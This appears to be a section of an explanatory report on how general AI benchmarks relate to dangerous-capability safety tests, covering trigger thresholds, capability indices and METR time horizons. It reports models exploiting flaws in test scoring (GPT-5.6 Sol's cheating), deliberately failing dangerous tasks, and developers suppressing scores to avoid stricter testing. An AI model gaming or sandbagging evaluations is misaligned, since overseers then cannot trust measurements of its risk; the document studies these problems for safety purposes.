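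Using the same tasks for both kinds of test doesn't help if people publish only the benchmark scores. TakeoverBench, a website that tracks dangerous abilities, shows one benchmark and its top score for each ability. It uses MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning tasks, for AI development. For political strategy it uses ForecastBench, a test of predicting events, though predicting an election is at most a small part of winning one. The site has also displayed top scores that were 13 months old, which is fine in a history of progress but misleading as a measure of current danger.

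### Benchmarks that trigger safety tests

A developer whose models are far behind the best may not need the most expensive safety tests. Magic, which develops coding models, therefore uses LiveCodeBench, an ordinary programming benchmark, to decide when it needs them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies, quotes the rule. If a model scores above 50% on the benchmark at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations and planned safeguards to its policy before releasing the model or developing it much further. If the evaluations aren't ready, Magic will halt development until they are.

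This trigger quickly became outdated. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the frontier, lists a LiveCodeBench score of 48.8% for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Magic's threshold was close to the score of one of the best models of mid-2024. GPT-5 was 0.84 units above that Claude model on the scale that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks. The frontier was rising by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap represents about a year and a half of progress. Any new model near the frontier would almost certainly meet Magic's threshold.

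An outdated trigger of this kind is still safe, because a developer that always runs the full tests misses nothing, but it saves money only for developers who are years behind. The meaning of Magic's threshold can also change, because LiveCodeBench adds new problems over time. The 48.8% was for problems from April to June 2024, so a policy needs to state which problems count.

A dangerous model that stays *below* the trigger would be a much bigger problem. A model trained on genetic sequences might be poor at programming and still help someone design a pathogen. METR's template therefore allows a developer to skip the full tests only if its models meet three conditions:

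- They score below a chosen line on every one of several general benchmarks.
- They score well below human experts, and below the leading models of early 2024, on cheap tests in risky fields.
- Nobody has specially trained them on chemical or biological data.

METR leaves the exact threshold scores blank but gives reference points. On LAB-Bench's questions about laboratory instructions, for example, human experts scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 57.4%, so the threshold would have to be below 57.4%. METR wants low thresholds because it considers simple benchmarks only an approximate proxy for risky abilities.

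A false alarm at this stage leads to one unnecessary round of testing. If missing a dangerous model would be 1,000 times as bad as that, then under the rule for false alarms and missed dangers, the developer should run the full tests whenever the probability of danger is above about 0.1%. The trigger for full testing should therefore be set at a much lower probability of danger than the decision to withhold a model.

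Other companies also test in stages. Microsoft runs a "leading indicator" assessment during and after the first phase of training, again before deployment, and at least every six months. Any model that shows frontier capabilities then gets a deeper assessment. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also has developers run lighter tests at chosen points. These tests don't have to meet its elicitation standards, but developers must still carry out a full assessment before putting a covered model on the market.

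G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, presumes that its model is below a danger threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that testers have found to be definitely below that threshold. This is reasonable if both teams drew out their models' abilities equally well, but G42 could make its model look safer by testing it badly. As developers lose the ability to rule out dangers in their best models, G42 will also have to use older, weaker models for comparison.

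In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) prefer to use the amount of computation used in training as the first filter. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can estimate this figure before training starts, and outsiders such as the company renting out the computers can verify it. A developer can get a lower benchmark score just by testing carelessly, but to get a lower compute figure it generally has to accept a less capable model.

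Training computation is a crude measure of danger. Improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's abilities as much as using 5 to 20 times more computation in training, and better algorithms get more ability from the same amount. Heim and Koessler therefore use computation only to find models that deserve closer testing, and leave decisions about safeguards mainly to capability evaluations. A developer could sensibly skip the full tests only if a model is low on both training computation and benchmark scores.

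### Benchmarks as a check on the testers

A general benchmark can also help outsiders judge whether a safety team elicited a model's capabilities well. One proposal is for the team to run a public coding benchmark such as SWE-bench with the same methods it uses for its dangerous-capability tests. Other teams have published results on the benchmark, so an unusually low score suggests a poor harness. This comparison is most useful when a developer keeps its harness secret. The developer could also run the same model with the best open-source harness and show that its own does at least as well.

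Running a standard benchmark on the same harness as a dangerous-capability evaluation could reveal faults that the evaluation alone would miss. After a puzzlingly low score on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's researchers found that the harness was discarding the model's reasoning after every move. A team that used the same harness only to test bioweapons skills might never have noticed the fault, because a low score on that test would have been reassuring.

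A low score on the general benchmark is a strong reason to distrust a low score on the dangerous-capability evaluation. A high general score is much weaker evidence that the low dangerous-capability score is accurate, because the model may refuse only the dangerous tasks or deliberately fail them, as GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did on biology and chemistry questions. Models have also seen some SWE-bench Verified problems in training, and a model that remembers a solution can do well even with a bad harness.

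The check would be more convincing if the benchmark were new and tested skills close to the dangerous ability. A team testing for hacking could use ordinary debugging tasks, and a team testing for biological weapons could use harmless laboratory planning tasks. Good scores would show that the testers can get skilled work out of the model in that field, but they would not show that the model was trying on the dangerous tasks.

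### Putting every test on one scale

Scores on different benchmarks aren't directly comparable, since 40% on one may be harder to achieve than 90% on another. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 41 benchmarks into one measure of general ability. Epoch AI took the basic method from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. If models A and B were both tested on one benchmark, and B and C on another, B's results make it possible to compare A with C.

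The index uses the logistic model described earlier, in which a score depends on the gap between a model's ability, C, and a benchmark's difficulty, D. For their published version, Ho and colleagues started every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope, α, at 1. They then used a program to adjust these values until the predicted scores were as close as possible to 1,324 real ones. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because those models provided too few links.

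The resulting scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. The size of a unit is also arbitrary, since halving every ability and difficulty and doubling every slope leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-5's ability of 2.65 has meaning only in relation to other models and benchmarks.

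Nobody can read a danger threshold directly off a scale like this, but a safety team could mark one by adding a dangerous-capability test to the data. Suppose that the team has decided that a success rate of *s* on its test is the threshold. Setting *s* equal to σ(α(C − D)) and solving for C gives the ability at which a typical model would reach it:

**C = D + ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) / α**

For example, if a hacking test had a difficulty of 4.0, a slope of 2 and a threshold of 10%, the line would be at 4.0 + ln(1/9)/2, or about 2.9. GPT-5 would be 0.25 units below it, which is less than six months of progress at the usual rate.

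That margin could easily be wrong. The method would probably overestimate the hacking test's difficulty, as it does for other new tests that few models pass. If the true difficulty were 3.7, the line would be at 2.6 and GPT-5 would already have crossed it. The top ten models in Ho and colleagues' data were all within about 0.2 units of one another, so even a small error in placing the line could misclassify most of them.

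The data are also poorly suited to safety decisions. Many of the scores come from outside teams that used different harnesses for different models, and few of those teams would have tried to measure the most a model could do. A safety team could use a line on the index to estimate when to expect trouble, but it would still have to run the hacking test to find out whether a particular model has crossed that line.

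Many developers haven't defined their danger thresholds precisely enough to place them on any scale. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' safety policies, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. A better scale wouldn't fix this, because the companies would still have to decide what those words mean.

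### Measuring ability in hours

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit. METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks and records how often it succeeds at each. It then fits a logistic curve with the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty. If *t* is the time a task takes a skilled person and *h* is the model's horizon, the probability of success is:

***p* = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))**

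A model has a 50% probability of completing a task as long as its horizon, and β sets how much that probability falls each time the task doubles in length. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon isn't how long a model can run. A model might finish a task with a 10-hour horizon length in a few minutes.

The 50% point is convenient for comparing models, but a safety team may need a different one. If β is 0.7 and the horizon is 10 hours, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about two and a half hours and 1% of the time on tasks of about 950 hours, or 24 working weeks. The last figure is too far beyond the length of METR's tasks to take literally, but it shows that a criminal who can make hundreds of attempts might get results from a model on tasks much longer than its horizon.

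METR has tried to connect time horizons to danger. Its 2024 protocol suggested one hour as a very cautious threshold below which a catastrophe was unlikely. In late 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes) for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but still judged that the model posed a low risk of automating AI research or of copying itself and evading control. The two measures are calculated slightly differently, but the model was clearly beyond the level the earlier threshold was meant to mark.

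METR based its judgment on more than the time horizon. It had already concluded that small improvements on models like GPT-5 were unlikely to pose these risks. The new horizon fit the existing trend, and METR found no important changes in the model's design, training incentives or access to tools. The horizon helped to show that the model was a small improvement on earlier ones, but METR didn't treat any particular number of minutes as safe.

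GPT-5.6 Sol then exposed a serious weakness in the measure. OpenAI gave METR (2026) access to the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard harness. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on what it did with those attempts, as R&D World reports:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
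|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide interval. The 270-hour figure was far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

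The choice of rule affects both Sol's ranking and conclusions about its safety. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the 11.3-hour estimate puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6. If someone had set a danger threshold at a 40-hour working week, Sol would be below it under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two.

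Counting cheating as failure is fair for a leaderboard, since the rule applies to every model and rewards honest solutions. But it lowers the score of a model that cheats often, even if the model could have done the work properly. The horizon then partly measures propensity to cheat, and a safety team could underestimate the model's capability. Counting cheating as success can overstate capability, because a model that exploits a flaw in the scoring software hasn't shown that it can complete a week-long programming project.

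The best remedy is probably to close the loopholes and run the tasks again, as testers do with other failures that hide a model's ability. The cheating also belongs in a safety report, because a model that finds and exploits flaws in its test environment shows a skill and a tendency that matter a great deal to the risk of a model escaping its developer's control.

### Predicting dangerous abilities from general ones

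If general ability predicted dangerous abilities closely, a developer could use cheap benchmarks to estimate the results of expensive safety tests. Ho and colleagues tested something similar with METR's time horizons. They used about 60% of the models in METR's data to fit a straight line between general ability and the logarithm of the horizon, then checked it on the other 40%. The general scale explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). The fitted relationship, with the horizon in minutes, was:

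**time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)**

A model with an ability of 1.60, like GPT-4, should have a horizon of about 4 minutes, and one with an ability of 2.65, like GPT-5, about 3 hours.

Single benchmarks were usually less accurate. GPQA, a set of science questions, had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but it shared only about ten models with METR's data, and a close fit is easy to get with so few points. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so its predictions were worse than always guessing the average. This is surprising for a coding benchmark, and it shows that a test can closely resemble the target and still predict it badly.

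These results don't establish that general benchmarks predict danger. METR's tasks mostly measure software skills, and an attacker needs other skills too. Nearly every AI ability also improved over the same years, so almost any two scores would correlate. A safety team needs to know whether the general index can distinguish two models released at about the same time when one is much better at something dangerous.

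Researchers saw an earlier version of this problem in tests of truthfulness, bias and similar qualities. Vaccaro and colleagues cite work on "safetywashing", which found that scores on safety benchmarks often rise with general ability. A developer could present an ordinary gain in general ability as progress on safety. The same pattern in dangerous abilities would mean that models become more dangerous as they improve. But an overall correlation across models from several years ago doesn't show how dangerous the next model will be.

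Results for two Claude models suggest that the general index can miss differences that matter when choosing safeguards. Ho and colleagues estimated nearly the same ability for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2.22) and Claude Opus 4 (2.26). Vaccaro and colleagues list Anthropic's results for both models in a test in which people reconstructed a virus. They divide people's performance with the model by their performance without it, so a ratio of 1 means no uplift. The ratio was 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.82 for Opus 4. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with ordinary safeguards but could not rule out that Opus 4 needed stronger ones.

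This comparison is suggestive at best. The tests used to measure the two models' abilities set different limits on how long each could reason, and Anthropic didn't publish how many people took part in the virus test. Uplift results can also vary a lot for the same model. In trials where people drafted plans to acquire a biological weapon, Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a ratio of 2.1 for that model, while its report on the Claude 4 models gave 1.5 for the same model.

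In May 2026, UK AISI reported that new models had exceeded its earlier trends for hacking ability, while Epoch AI's general index stayed roughly on its own trend that year. Developers may have concentrated on programming and long tasks with tools, which would improve hacking more than it would raise the index, an average of 41 benchmarks. UK AISI's tasks may also happen to suit the newer models. In either case, a safety team that predicted hacking ability from the general index would probably have underestimated it.

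Vaccaro and colleagues propose a more careful method. Researchers would run uplift trials on several models, then use regression to estimate how changes in benchmark scores relate to changes in uplift:

***U* ≈ β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + … + β*ₙ* × BM*ₙ***

*U* is the uplift ratio, each BM is a benchmark score, and the β values are weights that the researchers estimate from the trials. They would use different benchmarks for each danger, perhaps graduate-level biology exams and a test of following instructions for biology, and general coding tests and exploit-writing challenges for hacking. A developer could then estimate a minor new version's uplift in a day, and reserve human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeded a set level.

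The idea is sensible, but there is very little data for it. Vaccaro and colleagues' table lists nine public evaluations, of which only five give a ratio. Those five used different tasks and scoring rules and provide nine ratios in total, too few to estimate several weights reliably. Researchers would need to repeat the same trial on many models, including some with similar general ability, and then check whether the formula predicts the results for models that weren't used to fit it.

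Even a formula that passed this test might later become inaccurate. If a developer began training its models on laboratory photographs, for instance, uplift could rise without much change in the exam scores. The developer would also have a reason to keep its models' scores just below the level that requires a human trial.

### Whether to run one testing programme

The best argument for combining the two kinds of test is that they measure many of the same abilities. A model that can find a bug in a large program can do much of what is needed to find a security flaw, and METR's time horizons closely track general ability. Writing separate tasks for each kind of test is wasteful, particularly when the tasks take experts days to complete.

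Combining the two kinds of test could also make safety results easier to compare. Vaccaro and colleagues found that companies with similar promises about biological and cyber risks used incompatible tasks, scoring criteria and ways of reporting results. A shared set of tests, with the same human comparison groups, would let outsiders see whether one company's model gives more dangerous help than another's.

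Critics can reply that a task suited to measuring general ability usually measures the wrong thing for a safety decision. Open Philanthropy, for example, prefers a test of hacking to a test of general coding. As the invented suite of 40 tasks shows, a shared programme can meet this objection if the suite includes the blocking tasks and the testers report them separately. A second report can't make a general coding benchmark suitable for a safety decision if the benchmark has no such tasks.

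Testers can also manage the problem of elicitation by running a model with two harnesses, as ARC Prize did with GPT-6 Astra, and labeling the two results clearly.

Secrecy is harder to reconcile with a shared programme. Testers could keep the hazardous tasks private and publish harmless ones from the same field. The two sets would then need to be similar enough for results on one to help predict results on the other, and outsiders couldn't check this themselves.

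If benchmark and safety scores came from the same tasks, a developer that suppressed a model's hacking skill would also lower the model's advertised coding results, which would discourage sandbagging. But a public leaderboard would encourage companies to train models on those tasks, including the ones that help attackers. Developers could also suppress performance on only the eight blocking tasks, with little effect on the overall score.

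These arguments are reasons to share harnesses, human comparison groups and ordinary tasks, and to keep a separate private set of tasks for the steps that matter most to an attacker. A leaderboard benefits from staying the same for years, but the team that makes the safety decision should be able to change its private tasks without waiting for everyone else to agree, because a threat model may change as soon as attackers or defenders do.

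### What could replace fixed benchmarks

Dangerous-capability evaluations and standard capability benchmarks both need new kinds of task. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the old approach to reasoning benchmarks as using text-only tasks that are easy to grade, take experts no more than several hours, and are still easier for experts than for AI. It treats this approach as obsolete and suggests dropping at least one of these requirements.

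Tasks with images are the easiest replacement to produce. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual and asked which step each part first appeared in. In May 2026, the top models got about 40% right, while people could probably do the task in well under half an hour. Images also matter when testing for some dangers, since a novice in a laboratory may need help with something that is hard to describe in words.

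Longer tasks could include large software projects or a long series of card games, in which a person would gradually improve. These are closer to real attacks, which also take many steps and reward learning from mistakes. But a test doesn't stay hard just because it is long. On one benchmark that fills a model's memory with data, Claude Mythos scored 80%, while earlier models had scored below 40%.

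Another option is to use tasks that are hard to grade and have existing judges assess the work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. Epoch AI suggests doing the same with law reviews, scientific conferences and writing contests. Safety testers could similarly ask experienced security teams to assess a model's attack plan as they would a colleague's. This would be slower and less consistent than automatic scoring, but the teams could recognize a clever plan that the test's designers hadn't expected.

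Testers can also use optimisation tasks, such as making a program run faster. These tasks have no maximum score, so models can keep improving after they pass the best human result, which makes the tasks very well suited to ranking models. They can also work for a threshold if someone can say how large an improvement would matter, as Anthropic did when it estimated how long an expert would need to achieve a 300-fold speedup.

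Epoch AI wants to keep some reasoning benchmarks alongside realistic tasks. When an agent fails a long task, testers still need to know whether it reasoned badly or failed for some other reason. The answer matters even more to a safety team. If a model failed to take over a network because it couldn't plan the attack, the next model may have to be much better to succeed, but if the model planned the attack correctly and got stuck on a login page, a small change to the harness might be enough.
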